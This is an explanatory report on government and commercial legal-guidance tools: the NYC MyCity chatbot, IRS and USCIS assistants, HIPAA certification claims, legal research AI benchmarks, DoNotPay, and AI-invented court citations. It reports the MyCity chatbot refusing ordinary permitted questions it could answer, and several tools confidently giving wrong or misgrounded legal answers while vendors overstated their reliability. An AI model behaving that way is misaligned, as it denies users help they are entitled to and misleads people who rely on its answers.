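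Microsoft said at the time that it was working to keep the chatbot's answers "grounded on the city's official documentation" (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*). Grounding means tying each statement to a supplied source. It would have helped with the tips answer, since no source supported the conclusion. But it can't make up for pages missing from the collection, and official pages sometimes simplify the law they describe, as US federal agencies' guidance does.

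The official setting probably made the errors more persuasive. The page said the chatbot was "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", and many answers came without links. Nobody has measured how much users trusted the chatbot, and The Markup found it hard to know whether anyone had acted on a false answer. The city's endorsement gave the answers no legal force, so a court hearing a claim over stolen tips would apply the Labor Law regardless of what the chatbot had told the employer.

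### Disclaimers, upgrades and closure

The city kept the chatbot online but changed the warning. The page had included a small note that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". Within days of the first report, a more prominent notice called it "a beta product" and told users not to treat its responses "as legal or professional advice". When reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior*.

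Adams admitted that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but argued that real users have to try new technology before anyone can fix it. An adviser to the mayor compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that improved over time. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told Offenhartz that the approach was "reckless and irresponsible". The comparison has some force, since the models did improve. But the city could have run a pilot with a small group of business owners and lawyers checking the answers, instead of using its public website.

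The city adjusted the chatbot's instructions in April 2024, then switched it to GPT-4 Turbo in May and GPT-4o in June, according to the City of New York's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022*. Fraser told the council that the chatbot now warned users when a question was "outside of the use case" and referred them to the disclaimer. The Markup noticed that the city seemed to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer.

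The chatbot also refused questions that it should have answered. The city expanded it in March 2025 to cover general city services, but the comptroller's auditors found that it was refusing questions about business licenses and trash collection. The city reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23. When the auditors asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from the property line, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again.

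The city and the comptroller also disagreed about how often the chatbot was right. The city's technology office put accuracy above 95 percent. The NYC Comptroller objected to how the office had counted questions, and calculated 84.8 to 92.7 percent for August 2025 from the number of questions asked. Their figures for negative feedback were even further apart, at 71 percent and about 2 percent, mostly because they used different denominators. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 people rated an answer, 50 of them negatively. Those 50 were 71 percent of the ratings and about 2 percent of the questions. Neither percentage measures accuracy, because people who rate an answer may be unusually annoyed, and people who don't may never learn that the answer was wrong.

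At the time of the December 2025 audit, officials had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta. Zohran Mamdani became mayor the next month and soon named the chatbot as a possible saving while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses* reports that a member of the mayor's transition team had seen the newsrooms' coverage and suggested the cut. By 4 February 2026, the chatbot's page carried a notice that the beta test had ended.

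### What a general disclaimer leaves out

Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of every 100 answers right, which is within the comptroller's range. A notice at the top of the page warns that answers may be inaccurate. The notice is the same for every answer, so it can't help a reader tell the right ones from the wrong ones. The reader can check all 100 or accept about 10 errors. Andrew Rigie, who represents the city's restaurants and bars, told Allen that having to go back to the lawyers after each answer "defeats the purpose".

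A disclaimer therefore has the same weakness as the assistant that answers "employee, 60 percent" every time. Users are also likely to heed the disclaimer less over time. A restaurant owner who has checked five answers about permits and found them correct has little reason to check the sixth, which may be the incorrect one about tips.

The chatbot's refusals varied by question, but they didn't show where it was likely to be wrong, because it refused questions it could answer and confidently gave wrong answers to others.

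Useful warnings would have been specific to each answer. The chatbot should have dated the minimum wage, so that an employer in April 2024 could see that the figure was from the previous year. It should have named the city's law in its answer about vouchers. In its answer about cash, it could have said that it had found no page on the subject and named the department to ask.

The mistake in the tips answer would have been the hardest for a user to catch. The new notice told users to double-check answers through any links provided. An employer who followed a link to the page on tip reporting would probably have found that the reporting rules matched the chatbot's description, and might have taken that as confirmation. The employer needed a warning that the page didn't address who may keep the tips.

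## US federal agencies' automated guidance

The model behind MyCity generated answers that nobody at City Hall checked before business owners read them. US federal agencies have mostly avoided that risk by writing their tools' answers in advance and having lawyers approve them. But an approved answer that is correct for most people can still mislead someone whose circumstances are different.

Two law professors, Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, studied the automated guidance of every federal agency from 2019 to 2023 (*Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance*, 2025). They did part of the work for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to administrative procedure. *Automated Agencies* (2023) compares the answers of two well-developed tools with the underlying law. Blank and Osofsky also conducted ten interviews in fall 2021 with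 officials who ran or supported such tools. They did not interview users, and they chose their examples to illustrate problems, so the study doesn't show how often the tools are wrong.

### The tools and the officials behind them

US Citizenship and Immigration Services launched its virtual assistant, Emma, in 2015. Users type a question in their own words, and the software identifies the topic, displays a prepared answer and opens a relevant web page. By 2020 Emma had responded to more than 35 million inquiries. Aidan, the Department of Education's assistant for student aid, works in much the same way.

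The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant gives more definite answers. A taxpayer picks a topic (there were 55 in January 2021) and answers a series of fixed questions. Each reply determines the next question, and the last screen gives a result, for example that an expense is not deductible. The IRS first built the system in 2008 for its telephone staff, who had been giving callers conflicting answers, and opened a version to the public in 2010. Officials told Blank and Osofsky that it received more than five million visits in 2020, about twice the normal number.

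The officials thought answers had to be very short. One said that users "don't read and they don't want a lot of content", and another cited tests in which people asked follow-up questions that the first answer had already covered. They were also confident that the answers were right. "None of the content itself could ever be inaccurate," one official said, because the agency had approved all of it. On this view, the only possible error is matching a question with the wrong approved answer.

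The agencies evaluated their tools by surveying users about their experience, and they tried to reduce how often a tool replied "I don't know". But a tool can also lower that rate by answering questions it should have passed to a person. Some officials believed users did not rely on the answers at all, although the IRS was advertising its assistant on Twitter to people with tax law questions.

### Simplexity

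Blank and Osofsky use "simplexity" to mean clear and simple government explanations of complex law that don't point out the complexity. Making the law itself simple would require changing it.

One of their examples concerns a student with a swimming scholarship. The university's letter says she will keep it as long as she is eligible for swim meets, which includes meeting fitness and health requirements. She may also have to attend fundraising events. Her parents ask the Interactive Tax Assistant whether the scholarship is taxable. The tool asks how much of the money was "payment for services" she had to perform as a condition of the scholarship. They choose "All" because they are thinking of the meets and the fundraising. After a few more questions, the tool tells them the scholarship is taxable.

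Under a 1977 IRS revenue ruling, an athletic scholarship isn't taxable if the university would not cancel it when the student cannot take part, for instance because of an injury. The tool has no question about this. Blank and Osofsky conclude only that the family may have had grounds to leave the scholarship out of her income. Their caution is justified, because the health condition in the letter suggests that an injury might end the scholarship. A better answer would have told the parents to find out whether injured swimmers keep their scholarships and linked to the ruling.

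The tool can also make unsettled law look settled. In another example, a car salesperson wants to deduct the cost of an MBA. The tool asks whether the job requires the degree, the salesperson answers no, and after a few more questions it replies that the cost is deductible. The IRS has repeatedly challenged such deductions in court, winning cases in 1983 and 1988 and losing others in 1977 and 2005. The tool doesn't ask why the salesperson pursued the degree or mention the conflicting decisions. Since 2018 the tax code has also barred most employees from deducting such costs, so a salesperson who is an employee probably couldn't take the deduction regardless of those decisions.

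Emma's answers could be accurate but too narrow. When the researchers asked whether a permanent resident could leave the country for eight months, it replied that trips of less than a year usually do not affect permanent resident status. But an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence that an applicant for citizenship needs. A warning about this was on a page several clicks away.

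### Who bears the cost

A family that wrongly reports a scholarship as income pays too much tax, and the government is unlikely to point out the mistake. If the family discovers the mistake after the deadline for amending the return, having relied on the tool does not extend that deadline, as the tax law professor Emily Cauble notes in *Disclaimers*. Someone who wrongly claims a deduction may never be audited, but if they are, they will owe the tax and interest, and perhaps a penalty.

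People with good advisers are less exposed to either error, because an adviser would look up the 1977 ruling or the MBA cases. Blank and Osofsky therefore expect the errors to harm mainly people who rely only on the tool. Audit rates are also uneven. *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* (Cauble, 2026) cites figures showing that the IRS audited 1 percent of 2017 returns claiming the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and 0.3 percent of other returns.

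### What a taxpayer can rely on

According to the IRS's *General overview of taxpayer reliance on guidance*, only guidance in the Internal Revenue Bulletin, the agency's weekly official publication, has value as precedent. Most IRS FAQs appear only on the agency's website. If an FAQ misstates the law as it applies to a particular taxpayer, "the law will control the taxpayer's tax liability". The same applies to forms, instructions and web pages.

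The Congressional Research Service's *Reliance on Treasury Department and IRS Tax Guidance* (2025) lists the sources that taxpayers can generally rely on in a dispute. These include final and temporary Treasury regulations, and the rulings, procedures and notices that the IRS publishes in the Bulletin. Taxpayers usually can't rely on proposed regulations, even though these count toward substantial authority.

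Although revenue rulings don't bind courts, the IRS requires its own employees to follow what it publishes in the Internal Revenue Bulletin, so a taxpayer whose facts are substantially the same can expect the agency to apply the ruling. An FAQ offers no such assurance, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers' interests, has warned that the agency may change its position at any time in an FAQ not published in the Bulletin. An AI assistant could reflect this difference by saying how the IRS should treat the taxpayer when it relies on a ruling, and how the IRS currently explains the law when it has only an FAQ.

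Penalties follow separate rules. The Interactive Tax Assistant doesn't count toward defenses such as substantial authority because it isn't on the Treasury's list of accepted sources. Most FAQs don't count either, but the IRS accepts those it issues in a fact sheet linked to a news release, such as its January 2026 FAQs on the new deduction for overtime pay.

Another defense, reasonable cause, depends on how the taxpayer behaved. In October 2021 the IRS announced that taxpayers who reasonably relied on any FAQ in good faith could use this defense against negligence and other accuracy-related penalties. The IRS now extends the protection to instructions, publications and pages on IRS.gov.

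| Source | Can the taxpayer hold the IRS to it? | Protection from penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Final or temporary regulation | Yes, if it is valid | Counts as authority |
| Revenue ruling in the Bulletin | Generally, if the facts are substantially the same | Counts as authority |
| FAQ in a fact sheet linked to a news release | No | Counts as authority, and reasonable reliance is a defense |
| Other FAQs, instructions and IRS.gov pages | No | Reasonable reliance is a defense |
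| Interactive Tax Assistant | No | Reasonable reliance is probably a defense |

The last entry is uncertain because the IRS's statement covers its web pages but doesn't mention the assistant. In *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance*, Zelenak wrote in 2025 that taxpayers can't use mistaken informal guidance even to avoid penalties. That is hard to reconcile with the IRS's statement, and Cauble accepts that a reasonable-cause defense may sometimes succeed.

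The tool's disclaimer says only that the answer is not "written advice" under section 6404(f) of the tax code, which cancels penalties caused by the IRS's own erroneous written advice. Few people who need the tool will know what that section does.

### The dispute over plain answers

The argument for plain answers begins with the lack of other help. In 2021 IRS staff answered only 11 percent of calls, and some IRS publications run to hundreds of pages. Many people have simple questions, which the tools can answer well. In April 2020, for example, the Interactive Tax Assistant correctly showed that the filing deadline had moved to 15 July because of the pandemic. Once a tool is built, each further answer costs the agency very little, and everyone who enters the same facts gets the same reply. Cauble adds that imperfect guidance could still leave people better informed than no guidance, although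 questions that depend heavily on individual facts may be unsuitable for automation.

Blank and Osofsky accept most of this. They object that users can't see where an answer departs from the law and so don't know when to look further. The short, personal style of the answers may also make people less likely to check. If the public sees only the simplified version of the law, Congress and the agencies face less pressure to fix laws that are vague or too complex.

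A survey by Cauble supports the concern about hidden departures from the law. In October 2023, 2,191 US adults read about a fictional taxpayer who had sought help from the IRS. Each saw text from a real IRS publication, real output from the Interactive Tax Assistant, or an invented helpline conversation modeled on that output. The share who interpreted the guidance in a way that conflicted, or might conflict, with tax law ranged from 29 to 95 percent across the 12 groups. Among those respondents, the share who were very or extremely confident in their interpretation ranged from 53 to 75 percent across the groups.

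Cauble chose guidance that seemed likely to mislead, so these figures are not a general error rate. Every group in the survey had guidance, so the survey can't show whether people would have done better or worse without it.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a tool can warn people with unusual cases without losing other users' attention. The officials feared that users would ignore longer answers, whereas Blank and Osofsky think a short notice with a link would be enough. The study didn't test such notices on users. But a tool would need them only on some topics, and an answer about a filing deadline, for example, could stay as short as it is now.

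### Saying when the law is unsettled

Blank and Osofsky propose that agencies tell users when the law is unsettled or conflicts with the tool's answer. Where possible, the tool should link to the contrary sources, including court decisions the agency disagrees with. A cautious person could then follow the agency's position, and someone with more at stake could consult an accountant or lawyer.

The IRS has given such warnings elsewhere. In the 2009 edition of Publication 17, its general guide to income tax, it used a caution symbol to mark a point where the law was unsettled. In a 2010 ruling on home equity debt, it acknowledged that the Tax Court had decided the question differently.

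Blank and Osofsky also suggest that, in such cases, a tool could default to the position that favors the government and add a warning. For the MBA, it would tell the salesperson that the cost isn't deductible but that some courts have disagreed. This would protect people from unpleasant audits, but those who can't afford advice might give up deductions that a court would have allowed. An answer that describes the disagreement without choosing a default would treat them more fairly, though it would be harder to act on.

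In June 2022, ACUS adopted *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies*, a set of 20 recommendations based on a report by Blank and Osofsky. ACUS asks agencies to be "transparent about the limitations of the advice" when the law is unclear or unsettled, or when its application depends heavily on the facts. Where practicable, agencies should also give users access to the underlying statutes, rules and decisions. The mention of facts would cover the swimmer, whose problem was a missing question rather than unsettled law. But ACUS doesn't specifically ask agencies to say when a court has rejected their position.

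ACUS also recommends that agencies show when they last updated a tool and keep a public archive of changes. None of the agencies interviewed had such an archive, so users who wanted to show the answer a tool had given the year before would have needed their own saved copy.

Blank and Osofsky argued that reasonable reliance on an automated tool should protect users from penalties. ACUS asked agencies only to consider offering this protection and to announce their position prominently.

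### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Blank and Osofsky published a book in 2025, also called *Automated Agencies*. UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025) reports what Osofsky said about it that November. Typically only two or three people at an agency build and maintain a tool that millions consult, and they don't always hear when the law changes. Osofsky said the tools get answers wrong "a fair number of times" but gave no measured rate. Some agencies have improved their disclaimers and record-keeping since 2022.

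In June 2026 the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reported on a different IRS chatbot, which helps people who owe tax or have not filed a return. According to TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), the IRS had never assessed the chatbot's accuracy or effectiveness. The auditors followed 206 paths through its menus in March 2025 and found 29 responses that needed improvement. They also typed in 53 keywords. The chatbot failed to recognize 44 of them or gave an insufficient response, and some terms produced computer code.

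These results mostly concern the quality of service. The auditors' examples include broken links and a form without instructions, but no misstatement of tax law. The 29 faulty responses therefore don't mean that the chatbot gave wrong legal answers 14 percent of the time, and the IRS lacked the data to calculate the real figure.

The chatbot asked people whether its information had helped, but officials told the auditors that they did not collect or review the responses. Yet when the Taxpayer Advocate Service called for a measure of chatbot quality, the IRS replied that it already collected survey data. That may be true of the agency's other chatbots, but it isn't true of this one. The IRS accepted all nine of TIGTA's recommendations, and a senior official quoted in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) agreed that the agency needed "stronger performance measures and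 more reliable data".

The chatbot in TIGTA's audit used prepared responses, not generative AI. Zelenak reports that, as of the 2025 book, no federal agency was using generative AI to write personalized answers for the public or had said it was trying to. He thinks agencies fear public embarrassment more than legal claims, because people would forgive an error from a general chatbot that they would not forgive from an official one. At the time of TIGTA's report, the IRS's plans for AI were on hold indefinitely, pending a new strategy from the Treasury.

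Taxpayers can also ask general AI assistants. In April 2025, Zelenak asked the free version of ChatGPT whether someone who sold magazine subscriptions should have received a Form 1099, which reports payments to contractors. The Interactive Tax Assistant didn't cover the question, but ChatGPT correctly gave the threshold as $600 from a single payer. Congress has since raised the threshold to $2,000 for payments made from 2026 onward, so the answer now depends on the year.

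## What vendors claim about the law and their products

Unlike the agencies that Blank and Osofsky studied, many companies that publish legal information have something to sell. They may claim that the law requires their product, or that the product is reliable or complies with the law. Neither claim has legal force, because sellers have no power to make law or to interpret it for others.

Vendors' claims about the law and about their own products can still be useful evidence. A sales page about a legal duty may cite the regulation, which readers can look up, and a company usually knows better than outsiders what its product does. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citations in AI search, scores how well each type of source suits each type of question. On coding questions, it gives company documentation a 3 and developer forums a 5, because companies are authoritative about their own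 products but their advice may not hold beyond them. Similarly, a legal vendor's account of which documents its tool searches deserves more trust than its account of how good the answers are.

### Products sold as "HIPAA certified"

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the US statute behind the federal rules on medical privacy. One of those rules, the Security Rule, covers electronic health records and binds health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle records for them. According to CompliancePoint's *The Risks of Claiming HIPAA Certification*, companies that sell to healthcare providers often advertise themselves as "HIPAA certified" and display a matching logo.

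Suppose the manager of a small clinic sees such a logo and asks an AI assistant whether the clinic needs a certificate. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says in its FAQ *Are we required to certify our organization's compliance with the standards?* that nothing in the Security Rule requires a clinic to "certify" compliance. Section 164.308(a)(8) does require the clinic to evaluate its security policies and procedures periodically. It can do this itself or hire an outside firm, including one that calls its service "certification". But HHS does not endorse or recognize private certifications, and having one does not release the clinic from its duties. A trade newsletter from AAPC, an association for medical coders, also quotes HHS as warning that it may still find a violation after an outside firm has certified an organization.

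The clinic's legal duty is to carry out an evaluation, so a seller who says the clinic must be certified is presenting a product as a legal requirement. The assistant should cite the regulation for the duty and the FAQ for HHS's reading of it. The FAQ is only agency guidance, but it comes from the agency that enforces the rule. The certificate may still be useful, because the report behind it could help show that the clinic carried out an evaluation.

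Some commercial sources are good, so an assistant should not reject them all. CompliancePoint sells compliance services and says that customers often ask it for this kind of certification, but it tells them that HHS has approved no such certificate. This matches the FAQ. The CompliancePoint page is still marketing, so an assistant that can reach the FAQ should cite the FAQ instead.

A vendor can also face regulatory action over a compliance badge. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that SkyMed, a seller of emergency travel plans, had displayed a "HIPAA Compliance" seal on every page of its website for nearly five years. According to AAPC, the FTC said the seal gave the impression that someone had reviewed the company's privacy policies and found they met HIPAA's requirements. The US Department of Health and Human Services has been asking the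 public to report misleading claims about its role in HIPAA training and compliance since at least 2013.

### Whether models discount a seller's word

Several research groups have tested how language models weigh sources. None of the experiments below used legal questions, so they can only suggest how an assistant would treat a vendor's page that conflicts with an HHS FAQ.

The most direct test of commercial interest comes from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* In one experiment, models read recommendations about finance, real estate or medicine. The speakers differed in how close they were to the listener and in how much they would earn from the recommendation. The researchers compared the models' reactions with a formula for how a rational listener would react. It assumes that speakers choose their words according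 to a mixture of two rewards:

R_joint = λ × R_listener + (1 − λ) × R_speaker

Here λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. If λ is low and the speaker is earning a commission, the recommendation is weak evidence of the product's quality. The four large conventional models matched the formula closely, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.91. The reasoning models matched it less closely, and DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of only 0.33.

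The models did much worse on real advertising. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B how good the products were. The correlations with the formula fell below 0.2, and several were close to zero. Telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped, but only raised the correlation to 0.31 at best. A vendor's web page is more like these advertisements than like the short scenarios, because it is full of other detail and rarely mentions the seller's incentive. The three models are old now, so current ones may score differently.

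Models give some weight to official sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organizations, and attributed each fact to an invented source. Overall, the models favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The study did not include companies as sources.

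Repetition could overturn this ranking. When Schuster and colleagues showed a social media user's version twice and the government's version once, all 13 models switched to the user's version. When two users backed the same version but it appeared only once, the models still chose the government's version, so they were reacting to the repeated text rather than the number of people behind it. Telling the models to ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. If ten sellers copy the same sentence about mandatory certification, a search could return it ten times alongside a single FAQ.

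Models seem to be worse at distinguishing between sources of the same type. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site had given a different figure. A model that weighed reliability would change its answer more for a reliable site. The size of the change had a correlation of about 0.03 with the site's reliability and about 0.07 with its popularity. GPT-5, among the newest models in the test, did no better on reliability than the others.

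The models could partly distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each site first, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with established reliability scores. But even then, the correlation between reliability and the size of the change rose only to 0.089. Names can matter more in other tasks. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that swapping the outlets' names on news stories noticeably changed which stories models selected.

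AI models can also put too much trust in evidence that looks technical. In Pradhan and Goley (2026), *Trust, but Don't Verify*, six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, read workplace messages that disagreed about a figure. Adding valid statistics to one message made the models rely on it more, and adding statistically impossible ones increased their reliance about 74 percent as much. One of the impossible statistics was a margin of error that was far too narrow, which every model caught at least 95 percent of the time when asked to review that message alone. Models might likewise rely more on a vendor's white paper if it includes a precise but meaningless accuracy figure.

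How much web search helps depends heavily on what it finds. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) found that web search improved AI recommendations of nursing homes, where 36 percent of the citations led to government sites, mostly a public register of quality ratings. It made no discernible difference for doctors, where only 0.3 percent of the citations led to government sites and the answers relied on marketing and booking pages. Some of the nursing-home citations led to commercial sites that had repackaged the government's data, so a model can also get official information secondhand from a seller.

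An assistant could check separately whether a source supports a claim and whether its publisher stands to gain, as *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes. CompliancePoint's page would pass the first check but be flagged for commercial interest on the second. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) recommends showing such flags to users, with a note that a commercial interest doesn't make a source wrong.

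### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Companies that sell legal research tools have made strong claims about their reliability. In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext said its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and bought Casetext, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content, and one of its executives said retrieval reduced them "to nearly zero". According to *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study designed to test these claims, none of the companies had published evidence for them.

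The researchers wrote 202 legal questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before running the tests, so that they could not later pick only questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers entered the questions by hand into three commercial tools between March and May 2024, and people with legal knowledge, rather than software, graded the answers. A second grader checked 48 of the answers and agreed with the first grader on about 85 percent of them.

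The researchers first graded whether each answer was correct, and a single false statement made it incorrect. They then checked the citations in correct answers. An answer was "grounded" if valid sources supported its main points, "ungrounded" if it gave no sources for them, and "misgrounded" if it cited a source that did not support them or did not apply. In their example, an assistant correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning, so the answer is misgrounded.

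Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. They counted refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete.

| Tool | What it searches | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Cases, statutes, regulations and commentary | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Cases, statutes and regulations | 42% | 25% | 33% |
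| Ask Practical Law AI | Articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers | About 20% | 62% | About 17% |

The last two columns are best read together, because Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave far fewer complete answers. Among complete answers, nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's. Thomson Reuters describes the product as limited to practice articles, which helps explain the incomplete answers, since those articles will often have nothing on the question.

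Westlaw's result is partly due to the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer has more chances to contain a false statement. The percentages show that retrieval had not eliminated hallucinations, but they don't measure how often lawyers got bad answers in daily use, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, though GPT-4 had no legal database and was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

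LexisNexis's promise could still be true on its narrowest reading, since the company promised linked citations and the links did generally lead to real documents. But when the researchers asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. A lawyer who read "hallucination-free" as a promise about the answer would have been misled. Misgrounded citations like this one are harder to catch than the invented cases that courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing. A simple search exposes an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the answer.

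### Confusing which court or source controls

Many of the errors concerned authority. Magesh and colleagues found that an inapplicable source, such as an overruled case or one from the wrong jurisdiction, contributed to 38 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, 34 percent of Ask Practical Law AI's and 23 percent of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors were more common at Westlaw, where they contributed to 61 percent of hallucinated answers.

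In one answer, Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a US Supreme Court decision on federal law. No state court can do that, and the Nebraska court had not cited *Millbrook*. In another answer, about whether a state could take the interest on clients' money held by lawyers, the tool gave the ruling of a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel. A reader who checked only the case name and the court would have missed that a larger group of the same court's judges had reheard the case and overruled the panel.

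Lexis+ AI made settled law look open. Asked what an employee must prove in a claim of retaliation for taking family or medical leave, it replied that the Eleventh Circuit had not definitively ruled on the standard. It cited *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.*, a 2023 decision of that circuit, for one standard and two trial court decisions for another. But *Lapham* controlled, and the trial court decisions were older and had less authority. An assistant that tried to be cautious by reporting every disagreement it found would also make settled law look open.

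An answer from Ask Practical Law AI shows why the date matters. Asked whether the Fifth Circuit allowed a ban on buying firearms for people under domestic-violence restraining orders, the tool answered yes and cited an article from its own database. But the article reported that the Fifth Circuit had held the federal ban on possession unconstitutional in *United States v. Rahimi* (2023). The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, two months after the test, so the tool's answer would be broadly right today, though the article it cited still would not support it.

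Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system wrote the text first and then suppressed citations to cases that Westlaw had marked as bad law. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers removed the citation that would have led them to the error.

### The vendors' replies and a newer test

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the study covered only its Practical Law tool. The company granted access after that version came out, and the researchers then added figures for Westlaw. After the test, LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI and stated that "our promise is not perfection", but it still promised that all linked citations were hallucination-free. Magesh and colleagues did not test the new version.

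A newer paper, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026), tested both companies' tools for surveying the law of all 50 states at once. Westlaw advertises "current and thorough findings", and LexisNexis says its tool does in minutes what used to take weeks. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from a person's benefits. They took the correct answers from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile by hand.

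Westlaw's tool got 58 percent right and Lexis+ AI got 64 percent. Westlaw's tool reported 596 provisions that were not in the department's survey, which would have given a lawyer many false leads to check. For Alaska, it cited unrelated sections of the law to support a wrong answer on food stamp debts. Lexis+ AI, by contrast, found only 29 percent of the provisions in the survey, and a lawyer using it might not have known that any were missing.

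STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped build, scored 83 percent. When Afane and colleagues checked its apparent mistakes against the statutes, many turned out to be real provisions that the department's lawyers had missed, and its score rose to 92 percent. They made these corrections mainly for STARA, so the 92 percent is not comparable with the commercial tools' scores, and some of Westlaw's 596 extra provisions may be real too. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to leave out background that they gave the other systems. Even so, the two commercial scores fall far short of the advertised thoroughness. They don't show whether the products in the 2024 study have improved, because the survey tools do a different job.

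### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell mainly to lawyers, who can check an answer if they take the time. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to consumers and promoted its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC charged that the service did not live up to the claim that it could substitute for a human lawyer's expertise.

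The FTC treated "robot lawyer" as a factual claim that needed evidence rather than a slogan. In its complaint, it alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed at the level of a human lawyer when it produced legal documents and gave advice. It also alleged that the company had not hired or retained attorneys to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features.

DoNotPay agreed to settle, and the commissioners voted 5–0 to approve the final order on 16 January 2025. The order requires the company to pay $193,000 and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. The order binds only DoNotPay, and the settlement did not establish how often the service's legal advice was wrong.

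## Wrong citations in court filings

The DoNotPay settlement didn't establish how often the company's advice was wrong. Court records can't provide an error rate for AI tools either, but they describe individual errors in unusual detail because judges look up the cases that lawyers cite and record what they find. Some of the cited cases don't exist, and others are real but don't support the point they're cited for, like the misgrounded citations that Magesh and colleagues found in commercial research tools.

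### What the tracker counts

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, though he makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database doesn't cover fake citations in general, or filings in which AI caused no problems.

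In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reported 2,203 court matters in the database, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 matters (42 percent), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

The total grew from 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 1,545 in early June 2026, according to the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). About two thirds of the entries come from the United States, according to the June count in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) and an October count by the vendor Vaquill (2026). The yearly figures also keep changing after the year ends. Demir's numbers imply 939 matters from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held in late December, so Charlotin must have added many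 older decisions since. The figure for 2026 will probably rise in the same way.

None of these numbers is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI or how many of those filings contain wrong citations. An error enters the database only if someone notices it, a court writes about it, and Charlotin learns of the decision. The total can also rise while models improve, because more people use them or because opponents have started checking every citation. Charlotin has a commercial interest, since he offers a citation checker with paid plans, but readers can check the entries against the courts' decisions.

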